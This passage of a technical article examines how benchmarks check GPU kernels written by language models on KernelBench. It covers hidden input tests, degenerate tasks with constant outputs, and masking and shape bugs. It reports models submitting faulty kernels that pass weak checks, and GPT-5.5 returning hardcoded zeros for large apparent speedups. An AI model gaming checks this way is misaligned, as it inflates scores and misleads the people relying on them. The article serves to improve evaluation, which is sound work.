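Repeating this pattern over the full table leaves the gap at 0.4. When the predictions depend only on the column, the gap equals the covariance between predictions and targets, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. The covariance is close to zero when the two are drawn independently, but a trained model's predictions tend to match their targets, so the bug would probably appear in real use.

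### The KernelBench-Verified tests

*KernelBench-Verified*, published in July 2026, adds tests that vary the sign and magnitude of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues evaluated seven models on the 250 KernelBench problems: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote five kernels per problem. A kernel had to match the reference on four versions of the standard inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01 and negated.

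The researchers changed only floating-point values, not integers or shapes, because they consider it legitimate to optimise a kernel for one size. They first ran the reference on every version and dropped those that produced NaN, infinity or an error. This removed two of the 1,000 combinations, including the cumulative product of the tripled values.

The study also made PyTorch harder to beat by letting it use TF32, a mode that runs fp32 matrix multiplications on faster hardware at slightly lower precision. The table shows how many problems each change affected.

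| Problems | Hidden tests only | Faster baseline only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single operations | 26 | 16 | 0 | 58 |
| 100 short sequences | 2 | 32 | 5 | 61 |
| 50 whole networks | 1 | 5 | 1 | 43 |
| All 250 | 29 (11.6%) | 53 (21.2%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

Under the hidden tests, a problem counts toward the 11.6% if at least one model had a kernel that passed on the standard inputs but failed on one of the four versions. The figure is therefore not the error rate of any one model. GPT-5.5 still solved 99% of the single operations under the new tests, because it needed only one correct kernel out of five.

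Negating the inputs caught the most failures for every model and at every level of difficulty, probably because the standard inputs were all positive. About 30% of those failures also showed up at one of the other two scales.

*Measuring the Checker* (2026) tested the suite on 8,215 kernels with small planted faults, covering 235 problems. The suite caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faulty kernels than the official KernelBench check. The four input versions contributed 4.0 points, and a tighter tolerance contributed 4.5. "Tighter" must mean tighter than KernelBench's original 0.01, because the suite's 0.001 is looser than the newer default of 0.0001. Some of the failures behind the 11.6% may therefore come from the tolerance rather than the inputs, but Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two causes.

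*Measuring the Checker* also notes that all four versions only rescale the inputs. Multiplication can't turn values between 0 and 1 into values between 1,000 and 1,001, or produce both positive and negative values from a tensor that has only one sign. On a task with uniform inputs, the faulty sum of absolute values would therefore pass all four tests.

### How much of the lost speedup came from wrong answers

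Under the new rules, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the faster baseline rather than from wrong outputs. On short sequences of operations, the new baseline alone cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 and the baseline then cut it to 0.90.

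The ReLU kernel could account for over a third of that drop from 1.37 to 1.17. The benchmark uses a geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root. With about 100 problems, one wrong kernel with a 374-fold speedup can raise a model's mean by 6% compared with a kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed, because the 100th root of 374 is 1.06.

### Faulty kernels that passed all four tests

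A code review by Zhang and colleagues found faults that the four tests had missed. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, reviewed the 453 fast kernels and raised no objection to 405 of them. Both models flagged six kernels, and the researchers judged four of those six to be faulty.

The hinge-loss kernel was one of the four. Another was the cumulative-product kernel, which goes wrong only if NaN or infinity follows a zero.

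Gemini 3 Flash wrote the third, for NetVLAD, a network that sorts features into clusters. The reference scales the vector for each of 32 clusters to length 1, joins the vectors together and scales the result to length 1 again. For the last step, the kernel divided by √32 instead of computing the joined vector's length. This is correct as long as every cluster receives some features, as it does with the benchmark's random inputs. If eight clusters were empty, the true length would be √24, and the kernel's output would be 13% too small.

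Claude Sonnet 4.6's kernel for an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, was a borderline case. The reference starts from a random internal state and the kernel starts from zeros, but after 512 steps the starting state has almost no effect on the output. A much shorter sequence would show the difference, but it would also make two runs of the reference with different random states disagree.

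Four faulty kernels out of 453 is 0.9%, which is probably an undercount. Claude flagged eight more kernels. The researchers say these simplify transposed convolutions incorrectly but still produced outputs within the tolerance. If so, at least 12 of the 453 (2.6%) compute the wrong function. GPT-5.5 flagged another 34, mostly over NaN and other edge cases. Running each suspect kernel on inputs chosen to expose the alleged fault would have settled many of these disagreements.

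### Drawing from several distributions

KernelBench's optional `rand_mix` function, as Scaling Intelligence describes it, draws from five distributions:

- normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1
- uniform between −1 and 1
- Laplace, which is symmetric around zero but has more extreme values than the normal
- exponential, which is always positive
- lognormal, which is always positive and occasionally very large

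A Laplace value falls outside ±5 about once in 150 draws, compared with once in 1.7 million for a normal value. About four lognormal values in a million exceed 88.7, so a large tensor of them would probably expose a softmax kernel that doesn't subtract the maximum.

A tester can choose one distribution or let the function pick. Suppose it picks one of the five distributions with equal probability in each of five rounds. The ReLU shortcut goes undetected only if every round uses an exponential or lognormal distribution, which has a probability of (2/5)⁵, or about 1%. But a fault that only lognormal values reveal goes undetected with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 33%. Using each distribution once also takes five rounds and guarantees a lognormal test.

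`rand_mix` would not help catch the hinge-loss bug, because it only changes the distribution of individual values and the predictions would still be unrelated to the targets.

### Choosing values to suit the operation

It is better to choose test values based on what the operation does. Wherever the reference compares a value with a threshold, the test needs values below, above and exactly at the threshold. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a tool that compares kernels algebraically instead of running them on sample numbers. The tool found 82 bugs in production kernels, seven of which appear only with special values that random tests rarely produce. One is in hardshrink, which should return zero for inputs from −λ to λ and leave all others unchanged. The faulty kernel also leaves λ unchanged. With λ = 0.5, a uniform fp32 draw equals 0.5 roughly once in 20 million tries, so a small random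 test will almost certainly miss the bug unless the tester adds 0.5 to the inputs.

The tester should also look for steps that lose precision or overflow, such as subtractions, divisions and exponentials. If an operation combines several inputs or averages over a table, the rows and columns need to differ in ways that affect the answer. *RESOLVE* follows this approach by choosing from ten families of inputs for each operation, including sparse tensors, tied values and numbers that nearly cancel. For the operations discussed here, the choices might look like this:

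| Operation | Where faults can hide | Values to include |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU | Below 0 | Both signs in one tensor, and 0 itself |
| Hardtanh | Beyond −1 and 1 | Values inside, outside and exactly at the limits |
| Softmax | Above 88.7 in fp32 | A row of 100s, and a row with one large outlier |
| Normalisation | Variance small compared with the squared mean or with ε | Values from 1,000 to 1,001, and values scaled by 0.01 |
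| Attention | Scores neither almost equal nor very far apart | Scores a few units apart |
| Hinge loss | Targets matched to the wrong predictions | Columns with different averages that follow the targets |

Settings such as ε are inputs too. Six of the bugs that Vu and Tan found produced errors below the tolerance. In one, a normalisation kernel recovers the variance from a stored value but adds ε where it should subtract it, so the result is too large by 2ε whatever values the input tensor contains. The error is 0.00002 when ε = 0.00001 and 0.2 when ε = 0.1.

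Extreme values can also make correct kernels fail. *Measuring the Checker* tried a test generator with a very wide range of magnitudes. The generator caught 86.2% of the planted faults, but it also rejected correct kernels 107 times at the top of its range. The normalisation test can have a similar problem if its inputs are around 100,000 instead of 1,000, because neighbouring fp32 numbers are then 0.008 apart and rounding the mean can push a correct kernel outside a tolerance of 0.001. A tester can check for this by running a kernel known to be correct, in the same number format, on every proposed input. If that kernel fails, the input is too extreme or the tolerance is too tight.

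The inputs must also be valid for the operation. Negating a list of probabilities, for example, produces numbers that can't be probabilities. The reference may still return an ordinary number for them, so checking its output for NaN won't always catch the mistake.

Extra inputs take time, but a harness doesn't have to run all of them on every attempt. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system that builds on its own earlier kernels, runs the official test on every candidate but tries special values and extra shapes only on kernels that become the best of their run. *Measuring the Checker* keeps the standard random input and adds one more input per problem, chosen for the planted faults it catches.

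## Benchmark problems whose output hardly depends on the input

On some benchmark tasks, called degenerate problems, the correct output is constant or varies by less than the tolerance when the input changes. Even with well-chosen test values, a kernel can pass these tasks without reading its input, and one that attempts the full computation can pass despite serious mistakes.

### Why an output may not vary

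Sometimes the operations cancel algebraically. The n proportions that softmax returns for a row of n numbers always sum to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. For [0, 1, 2], the proportions are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and their mean is 1/3. No choice of inputs can distinguish a kernel that computes the softmax from one that just returns 1/n, because both are correct.

In other tasks, the output is constant only for the inputs the harness draws. The expression relu(x − 2) is zero for every x below 2, so uniform values between 0 and 1 always give zero. An input of 2.5 gives 0.5, which exposes a kernel that returns only zeros. Standard normal inputs would also work, since about 2.3% of them are above 2. METR gives this expression and the mean of a softmax as examples of tasks its filters removed from KernelBench.

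An output can also vary by less than the tolerance. A softmax over 16,384 numbers returns values that average about 0.00006, so an all-zero output passes at KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01. With uniform inputs between 0 and 1, it even passes at the newer tolerance of 0.0001, because the largest outputs are about 0.000097. Different inputs solve this problem. For example, a row containing one 10 and 16,383 zeros has a largest output of 0.57, so an all-zero output fails.

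Changing the inputs can't always make small outputs larger, though. Suppose a task computes a sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by 0.001. No input can raise the output above 0.001, so with a tolerance of 0.01, the tester has to change the task or the comparison instead.

The output of the hinge-loss task from the previous section varies by about as much as the tolerance. The correct loss is roughly 1 minus half the average target. The average of 32,768 random targets, each +1 or −1, has a standard deviation of 1/√32,768, or 0.0055, so the loss is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.0028. The tolerance that Zhang and colleagues used allows an error of about 0.002. A kernel that always returned 1 would pass one draw of the standard inputs about 53% of the time. At the original tolerance, which allows an error of 0.02, it would pass almost every time. Tripling the inputs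 would expose this kernel, because the correct loss would then be about 2.8.

Some outputs are constant in most places. KernelBench's cumulative-product task computes running products along rows of 32,768 uniform values. According to Zhang and colleagues, the running product becomes too small for fp32 within about 150 steps, so more than 99% of the output is exactly zero. At a tolerance of 0.001, a kernel could compute the first 30 products in each row, fill in zeros for the rest, and almost certainly pass. Inputs between 0.999 and 1.001 would test the whole row, because the product would usually stay between about 0.7 and 1.4.

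### Problems 23, 80 and 83

Three of KernelBench's 100 short sequences of operations, problems 23, 80 and 83, return zero for every ordinary input.

Problem 80 multiplies its input by a weight matrix, keeps the largest number in each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. In the original version, which the Japanese company Sakana AI reproduces on its kernel leaderboard, the multiplication produces 128 rows of 1,024 numbers. Taking the maximum leaves one number per row. That number is its own mean, so the subtraction gives zero, and GELU(0) is 0.

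Problem 83 applies a three-dimensional convolution and group normalisation, takes the minimum of each value and a setting m, and then clamps the result to the range from m to 1. The code printed in *DICE* (2026), a paper on generating kernels with diffusion language models, uses the same variable, `min_value`, for m in both steps. The minimum leaves no value above m, and the clamp raises any value below m to m. Every value is therefore exactly m, which the task sets to 0. The last step, dropout, sets random elements to zero during training and has no effect on a tensor of zeros.

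Problem 23 applies a three-dimensional convolution and group normalisation, then averages all the values for each example. Group normalisation subtracts each group's mean, which makes the group's values add up to zero. For example, 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3 and become −2, −1 and 3. The sum is still zero after dividing by the standard deviation, so the average is zero apart from rounding.

Zhang and colleagues describe all three outputs as zero whatever the weights, but this isn't quite true of problem 23, because PyTorch's group normalisation also multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. These start at 1 and 0. If the three values above belong to different channels with scales 1, 1 and 2, the normalised values become −0.93, −0.46 and 2.78, and their average is 0.46. A kernel that returns zeros is correct for a freshly created layer but would usually be wrong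 for a trained one.

GPT-5.5 recognised that the output was constant in all three problems and returned zeros. The table gives its speedups over PyTorch in the faster TF32 mode and the kernel times calculated from them.

| Problem | PyTorch time | GPT-5.5's speedup | Implied kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1.54 ms | 71 times | 0.022 ms |
| 80 | 0.386 ms | 34 times | 0.011 ms |
| 83 | 4.27 ms | 235 times | 0.018 ms |

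Three such results can distort a benchmark's average. Their speedups multiply to about 567,000, and the 100th root of that is 1.14, so in a set of 100 tasks they raise the geometric mean by 14% compared with kernels that only match PyTorch's speed. Zhang and colleagues left them out and reported a mean of 0.85 for GPT-5.5 on the remaining short sequences. Including them would have raised it to about 0.98, almost level with PyTorch.

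### Is returning the constant a hack?

For problems 80 and 83, a kernel that returns zeros gives the right output for all finite inputs and any weights. Ordinary compilers make similar simplifications. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) accepts that the shortcut in problem 80 is arguably a valid optimisation, though not the one the task was meant to elicit. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used this shortcut so often in tests that the researchers dropped the problem, along with problem 24.

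The same study flags a kernel for review if it runs more than 10% faster than the hardware should allow for the full computation. This check can reveal that a kernel skipped work, but not whether skipping it was legitimate. The check also works only if the task is large enough. At problem 80's original size, the input and weights total only 2.4 megabytes, which an H100 can read in 0.7 microseconds. Launching a kernel takes longer than that, so even a kernel that only wrote zeros wouldn't look impossibly fast.

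A training system may also learn the shortcut as a general technique. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) trains a model to choose and apply written lessons about optimisation, called skills. In its showcase example, problem 83, the model with a skill named `hoist_invariant_scalars` uses the fact that `min_value` is 0 to skip the convolution and normalisation, and doubles the speed on its first attempt. Without the skill, it writes its own group normalisation, often fails the correctness check and averages 0.79 times PyTorch's speed.

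The printed kernel also has a separate path for nonzero values of `min_value`. That path looks wrong, though the listing may be abbreviated. It omits the minimum and clamps to the range from 0 to 1. If `min_value` were 0.2, the reference would produce 0.2 everywhere before dropout, but this code would leave a value of 0.7 unchanged. The benchmark always sets `min_value` to 0, so its test never reaches this path.

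Degenerate problems also hide unintentional mistakes. In problem 83, a kernel could use the wrong convolution weights or an unstable variance formula, and the minimum and the clamp would still turn every finite result into zero. The test therefore doesn't check the convolution or the normalisation, although the task's name suggests that it does.

### METR's filters and the robust-kbench audit

METR published the first of the audits described here in February 2025. It looked for three warning signs in KernelBench:

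- every output lies between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding error could dominate
- the output changes too little from one seed to another, so a kernel could return a stored answer
- the output is too uniform along one of the tensor's dimensions, so a kernel could compute one part and copy it

METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks and fixed others by varying their weights or inputs. It also fixed a different fault in recurrent networks that carried hidden state from one call to the next, by making them take that state as an input. METR said that some of the remaining tasks were probably still flawed, and that better weights or test inputs could have fixed many of the ones it removed.

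In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI applied similar filters to the 200 single operations and short sequences in the original KernelBench. The average speedup of their kernels was 3.13 on all 200 tasks and 1.49 after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. The paper also introduced a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench.

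Degenerate outputs can't explain that whole drop. Of the 88 contaminated tasks in the published tables, 62 failed only because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had judged the PyTorch baseline inefficient. The other 26 failed a test of the output itself. Lange and colleagues don't say how much each group contributed to the drop.

Their two example kernels show why the groups need separate treatment. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. The PyTorch reference does the full multiplication, including the zeros, while the generated kernel only scales each row and runs 51 times as fast. The generated kernel is correct, and its output depends on all the relevant inputs. The task is therefore a good test of correctness, even though the reference's unnecessary work makes it a poor comparison of speed.

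In the other example, problem 13 of the short sequences, the output didn't depend on the input at all. The original version averaged a convolution's output over all channels, leaving one channel, then applied softmax across it. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so every output was tanh(1), about 0.76, times a fixed scaling factor. The generated kernel hardcoded the 1 and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its code still contained the convolution loops but never used their result, so the compiler could delete them. If the reported 3.13 is an ordinary average over 200 tasks, this kernel accounts for 0.6 of it.

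*KernelFoundry* (2026), which describes an evolutionary system for writing kernels, uses the same filtered tasks for comparability but disputes two of the filters. It argues that an inefficient baseline doesn't make a comparison unfair, and that the language model's judgements were sometimes wrong. It also argues that the uniformity test is too strict, because an output with only two entries along a dimension can easily have a low standard deviation along that dimension. Dropping both filters would keep 223 of the 250 tasks.

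That smaller set of filters might still miss an obvious case. The tables in Lange and colleagues mark problem 83 only for an inefficient baseline, although its output is all zeros and should have failed every output test. They also mark problem 23 as having an acceptable output range. The runs may have used different settings, or the filter may have had a bug. A tester should check a filter against a few tasks whose output is known to be constant.

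### What KernelBench repaired

For the 2025 revision of KernelBench, Scaling Intelligence was more conservative and replaced a task only if it could not be repaired. It kept some tasks that METR had flagged, such as aggressive reductions, if they resembled real uses like classification or tested a useful edge case. A classifier's softmax produces many tiny probabilities, so removing every task with small outputs would leave out a common operation. (Scaling Intelligence's announcement says METR removed 43 tasks, but METR's own figure is 45.)

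Among the single operations, the revision corrected loss functions with extra dimensions and removed multipliers that shrank outputs almost to zero. It replaced two tasks, a product over one dimension and a cosine-similarity loss. Among the short sequences, it reordered operations that had cancelled one another, including softmaxes applied after a global mean, and restored missing linear layers. For whole networks, it gave biases a larger variance and made recurrent networks take their hidden state as an explicit input.

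The stated goal was for every short sequence to produce outputs that vary with the input and are large enough for errors to exceed the tolerance. Problems 23, 80 and 83 still did not meet this goal in Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 audit. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues again had to exclude all three in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026).

Tam and colleagues also excluded eight short sequences of operations that a kernel can simplify drastically but whose output still depends on the input. Problem 14, for example, multiplies an input x by a weight matrix, adds up the results, and scales the total. Adding up the matrix's rows first gives the same answer with much less work. If x is [1, 2] and the rows are [3, 4] and [5, 6], the full multiplication gives 11 and 17, which total 28. The rows add up to [8, 10], and multiplying that by x also gives 28.

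Zhang and colleagues kept all eight of those tasks, including three on which the best kernels ran more than 10 times as fast as PyTorch. Keeping them makes sense for a correctness test, because a kernel that gets the simplification wrong usually returns a wrong answer. Tam and colleagues were measuring optimisation skill over many attempts and didn't want one algebraic discovery to determine the score. Problem 13 is also among the eight. The revision made its output depend on the input, but a kernel can still avoid most of the work.

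### How to find degenerate problems

Zhang and colleagues searched all 250 tasks automatically. They ran each reference with three seeds on each of the four input versions used in their hidden tests, and looked for tasks whose output stayed the same across seeds in all four versions. They found only problems 23, 80 and 83. The search takes 12 reference runs per task and needs no generated kernels.

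Testing with the standard inputs alone would have flagged more tasks, mostly deep networks with random, untrained weights. If each layer shrinks the difference between two inputs to 40% of its previous size, only 0.00004% remains after 16 layers, and fp32 rounding can erase it. A ReLU layer can also output all zeros because its inputs happen to be negative, and a sigmoid's output can stay near 0 or 1. All the extra tasks that Zhang and colleagues flagged this way produced varying outputs under at least one of the other input versions, so they weren't algebraically constant.

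They call these extra cases false positives, but whether they are depends on what the tester wants to know. If the harness uses only the standard inputs, a kernel that returns a stored output could pass these tasks, even if other inputs would change the correct output. The tester should therefore check whether the output varies across the inputs the harness uses, and then whether any other valid inputs would make it vary.

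The variation also has to exceed the tolerance. The hinge-loss task passed the search because its output changes with the seed, even though a kernel that always returns 1 would often pass the test. Standard deviation is only a rough guide. A million normally distributed outputs with a standard deviation of 0.005 will include some about 0.024 from the mean. A constant output would then fail at a tolerance of 0.01, even though the filter used by Lange and colleagues would flag the task for having a standard deviation below 0.01. It is more reliable to run the harness's own comparison on outputs from different seeds:

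1. Fix the weights, run the reference on at least three seeds, and keep the outputs. If the weights changed too, an output that depended only on them would seem to depend on the input.
2. Compare each pair of outputs as if one came from a kernel and the other from the reference. Record the share of elements that differ by more than the tolerance. If there are none, a stored output would pass.
3. Repeat this with larger, smaller, negative and mixed-sign inputs, and with inputs that have a pattern across rows or columns.
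4. Change the weights and settings, including any scales and shifts that start at 1 and 0, and repeat the comparison with the new values fixed.
5. Submit some deliberately useless kernels, such as one that returns zeros, one that returns an earlier output and one that copies its first row to all the others. The harness should reject them all.

The share of elements in step 2 matters because a few varying elements can make a mostly constant output seem to depend on the input. In the cumulative-product task, the first few columns change with every seed, but nearly all the others are always zero.

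| On the harness's inputs | On other valid inputs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No element varies beyond the tolerance | None does either | Work through the algebra, then change the task or the comparison |
| No element varies beyond the tolerance | Many do | Change the inputs |
| Only a few elements vary | Many do | Add inputs that make the rest vary |
| Most elements vary | Most do | Keep the task |

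### Deleting, repairing or rescaling a task

Deleting a degenerate task is the quickest fix, and testers can recalculate old scores without rerunning any kernels. But deletion removes the task's operation from the benchmark, and different research groups delete different tasks. METR dropped 45, Zhang and colleagues dropped three, and Tam and colleagues dropped 12 (one because it had no valid reference timing). Average speedups on "KernelBench" can therefore cover different sets of problems, so researchers should list the tasks they left out when they publish a score.

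Repairing a task keeps the operation but changes the problem being tested, so old and new scores are not comparable. Repairing an algebraically constant task requires changing the reference or its settings. Problem 80 would work if it subtracted each row's mean before taking the maximum. Problem 83 needs different limits for its two steps. With a minimum against 0.5 and a clamp from 0 to 1, the values −0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 would become 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Problem 23 could keep its operations if the harness gave the normalisation layer random scales and shifts. The scales matter more because, with random shifts alone, the average would depend on the weights but not on the input.

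Rescaling suits outputs that vary meaningfully but are too small for the tolerance. For the softmax over 16,384 numbers, the harness could multiply both outputs by 16,384 before comparing them, with no change to the kernel. With uniform inputs, the correct values would then lie between about 0.58 and 1.58, and an all-zero output would fail even at a tolerance of 0.01. A tighter absolute tolerance has a similar effect. Lange and colleagues use 0.00001 in robust-kbench, which is small enough to distinguish these softmax values from zero.

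Rescaling a constant output can't make it a useful test. In problem 23, the reference's tiny nonzero values come only from rounding. Multiplying them by 100 million would turn rounding differences into large apparent errors, so the harness would reject correct kernels because they add numbers in a different order.

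## Shapes and data types

The tests so far vary a tensor's values but not its size or number format. Some faults appear only at certain sizes or in certain formats, so varying the values alone won't expose them.

### Blocks, masks and leftover elements

A GPU kernel usually cuts a tensor into fixed-size blocks, called tiles, and processes many of them at once. If a row has 1,000 numbers and each tile holds 256, the kernel needs four tiles, and the last one has 232 numbers and 24 empty places. A mask of true-or-false values marks the places that hold real data. In Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, a load instruction puts a fill value in the empty places, as *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026) explains, and a store instruction skips them. The programmer chooses the fill value.

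A row of 1,024 numbers fills all four blocks, so the mask is true everywhere, the kernel never uses the fill value, and a wrong fill value doesn't affect the result. The same size hides other mistakes, such as rounding down instead of up when dividing the row length by the block size. A kernel that rounds down processes only three blocks of the 1,000-number row and never writes the last 232 outputs. With 1,024 numbers the division is exact, so the kernel processes all four blocks either way.

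Benchmark tensor sizes tend to divide evenly into blocks. Both dimensions of KernelBench's ReLU tensor, for example, are multiples of 4,096. In September 2026, *Measuring the Checker* reported that the official KernelBench check missed 22.9% of planted boundary faults, such as a deleted bounds check or a wrongly rounded block count, but only 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus changed to a minus. The paper attributes the boundary misses to the evenly divisible sizes, because the code that handles leftover elements never runs.

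That can't be the whole explanation, because half of the missed boundary faults (200 of about 397) came from three edits that drop the first or last step of a loop, and those take effect at any size. One missing term in a long sum probably changes the result by less than the tolerance. Input sizes that divide evenly can also stop doing so inside a network. For example, a convolution with a window of 3 and no padding turns a width of 128 into 126.

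### A masking bug that also depends on the values

Suppose the softmax kernel that pads with 0 instead of minus infinity loads a row of three numbers into a block of four. For [−1, −2, −3], the first output should be

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.368 / 0.553 = 0.665

The padded position adds an extra 1 to the total, so the kernel returns 0.368 / 1.553 = 0.237 instead of 0.368 / 0.553 = 0.665. Any reasonable tolerance catches that error. For [10, 9, 8], however, the exponentials already total about 33,110, so the extra 1 changes the first output by only about 0.00002. The kernel passes at KernelBench's newer tolerance of 0.0001, even though the test uses an uneven size and runs the faulty code.

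If a row's exponentials add up to S and the kernel pads the row with k zeros, every output is too small by the fraction k/(S + k). The bug is harder to detect in a long row because S is large and the outputs are small. The table assumes values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a kernel that pads each row to the next power of two.

| Row length | Filled places | Largest error, roughly | Fails at 0.0001? | Fails at 0.01? |
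|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.00002 | No | No |
| 1,023 | 1 | 0.0000009 | No | No |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1,025 | 1,023 | 0.0006 | Yes | No |

An uneven size is therefore not enough. The tester can also use short rows or change the values. Subtracting 10 from every input leaves the correct softmax unchanged but makes S so small that the faulty outputs fall almost to zero. The code then fails the test on the row of 1,000 at a tolerance of 0.0001.

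Other masking bugs appear only with certain input values. A kernel that computes a variance may fill the empty place with 0, which is correct for the sum, but then subtract the mean from every place, including the empty one. For [2, 4, 6], the mean is 4, so the empty place becomes −4 and adds 16 to the sum of squares, making the variance 8 instead of 2.67. For [−2, 0, 2], the mean is 0, so the empty place stays at 0 and the answer is correct. Inputs centred on zero, a common default, can therefore hide this bug even when the test uses an uneven size.

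### Sarkar's comparison of input strategies

In June 2026, Sarkar compared seven methods of choosing test inputs on 26 kernels, 16 of them correct and 10 with a planted bug. He planted the bugs himself, copying mistakes language models are known to make, so the results don't show how often models make them. He ran each method eight times on each kernel, for a total of 1,456 runs on one RTX 3060 GPU.

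Two strategies inject NaN, infinity and other extreme values, which cause separate problems. The other five draw values uniformly from −10 to 10 and differ only in shape or data type. In the table, recall is the share of the 80 runs on faulty kernels in which the test failed, and a false alarm is a failure in any of the 128 runs on correct kernels.

| Strategy | Sizes | Data types | Recall | False alarms |
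|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1, 3, 7 | Each kernel's usual types | 62 of 80 (78%) | 0 |
| fp32 only | Mixed | fp32 | 59 of 80 (74%) | 0 |
| fp16 only | Mixed | fp16 | 59 of 80 (74%) | 3 (2%) |
| Default | Mixed | Each kernel's usual types | 57 of 80 (71%) | 0 |
| Regular | 128, 256, 512 | Each kernel's usual types | 51 of 80 (64%) | 0 |

The difference was clearest for two softmax kernels with masking bugs. Regular shapes caught neither in any run. Boundary shapes caught one in all eight runs and the other in five, while the default mix caught them in two and three runs, respectively.

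The likely cause of the 62% is that a row of one number needs no padding, so about a third of the boundary draws can't expose the second bug. Sarkar's tool also searched for the smallest failing input and stopped at a row of three numbers.

Boundary shapes were no better on the other eight bugs. With the two softmax kernels left out, boundary shapes caught 49 cases and regular shapes caught 51. Some bugs need a larger tensor to show up. The attention kernel that omits the division by √D is correct when D is 1 and only mildly wrong when D is small. Boundary shapes caught it in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for the default mix.

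FlashAttention reads its input in blocks and must rescale its running total when a later block contains a larger score. One planted bug omits the rescaling, which makes no difference if the input fits in one block. The published totals imply that boundary shapes caught this bug in one of eight runs and the default mix in three. Similarly, a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total after every 32 products is correct for any inner dimension up to 32.

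The percentages also depend on which bugs Sarkar chose. Five of the ten fail on any input, so every strategy has a recall of at least 50%. A harness that runs a kernel eight times would reject it if any run failed. By that standard, boundary shapes and the default mix each caught all ten bugs, and regular shapes missed at least two. This supports mixing small uneven sizes with sizes that span several blocks and leave a remainder, rather than Sarkar's recommendation to use boundary shapes alone as the pass-or-fail test.

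### Would a standard check pass a GELU twice too large?

One of the bugs that fail on any input is a GELU kernel missing its factor of one half. GELU(x) is 0.5·x·(1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is the error function, so the faulty kernel returns twice the right answer. Sarkar's companion paper, *The Correctness Illusion*, lists this kernel among nine that a benchmark-style check at one fixed shape would accept.

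The faulty code is very unlikely to pass. For an input of 1, the correct output is 0.841 and the faulty one is 1.683, but KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of only about 0.018. With inputs between 0 and 1, an element passes only if it is below about 0.02, which happens 2% of the time, so ten independent elements would all pass about once in 10¹⁷ tries. Sarkar explains the supposed pass by a tolerance larger than the error, but with these inputs the absolute tolerance would have to be about 0.84.

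Sarkar's experiments also support this. All seven strategies in the ablation, including the one with regular shapes, caught the GELU bug in every run. In the companion paper, the buggy GELU code failed 29 of 30 cases. The case it passed may have been a tiny tensor of strongly negative numbers, for which GELU is close to zero.

At least three more of the nine would fail an ordinary KernelBench-style check: a SiLU (another name for Swish) that doubles the input to its sigmoid, an RMSNorm (a normalisation layer) that omits a square root, and the matrix multiplication that overwrites its total. The claim does hold for the softmax bugs at even sizes, and for the leaky ReLU bug if every input is positive. It can also hold for a kernel that scales a row to length 1 but leaves out the square root. In a row of 65,536 uniform values, every correct output is below 0.007, so the error is within a tolerance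 of 0.01.

### Generating shapes that fit together

A tester can't choose the shape of each tensor separately, because most operations need matching dimensions. In matrix multiplication, for example, the first matrix must have as many columns as the second has rows. Sarkar therefore writes a schema for each operation. The schema for matrix multiplication has three dimensions, M, K and N. The inputs have shapes [M, K] and [K, N], and the output has shape [M, N]. For attention, the queries have shape [M, D], and the keys and values both have shape [N, D]. The generator picks one value for each dimension and builds all the tensors from those values.

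Typical sizes to test for a tensor dimension are 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. Three dimensions with five sizes each have 125 combinations. If that is too many to run, 25 tests can cover every pair of sizes from any two dimensions. The first two dimensions go through all 25 of their combinations, and the third is chosen so that each of its sizes appears with every size of the first and every size of the second.

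The dimensions of the test matrices should differ from one another. In one fault planted in *Measuring the Checker*, a kernel that multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix uses N instead of K to find the start of each row in the first matrix. If the first matrix is 2 × 3 and stored as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, its second row starts with 4, but when N is 2 the kernel starts reading that row at 3. Tests with square matrices miss this fault because N equals K.

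*AutoKernel* uses a fixed list of shapes and divides its checks into five stages:

1. A small input, such as 128 × 128, catches crashes and gross errors in under a second.
2. A sweep runs the kernel on 8 to 10 shapes and in three data types.
3. Extreme values test numerical stability.
4. Three runs on the same input must give identical bits.
5. Sizes such as 1,023, 1,537 and 4,097 test the masks.

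A failure at any stage rejects the kernel before the harness times it, and the whole check takes about 30 seconds. According to the paper, the second stage, a sweep of eight shapes, catches errors in leftover blocks. But for matrix multiplication, every size in the sweep is a multiple of 128, and the starter kernel uses 128 × 128 tiles. Only the fifth stage produces leftover blocks at that tile size. None of the eight shapes has three different dimensions, but each pair of dimensions differs in at least one shape, so the sweep can still expose a kernel that confuses any two.

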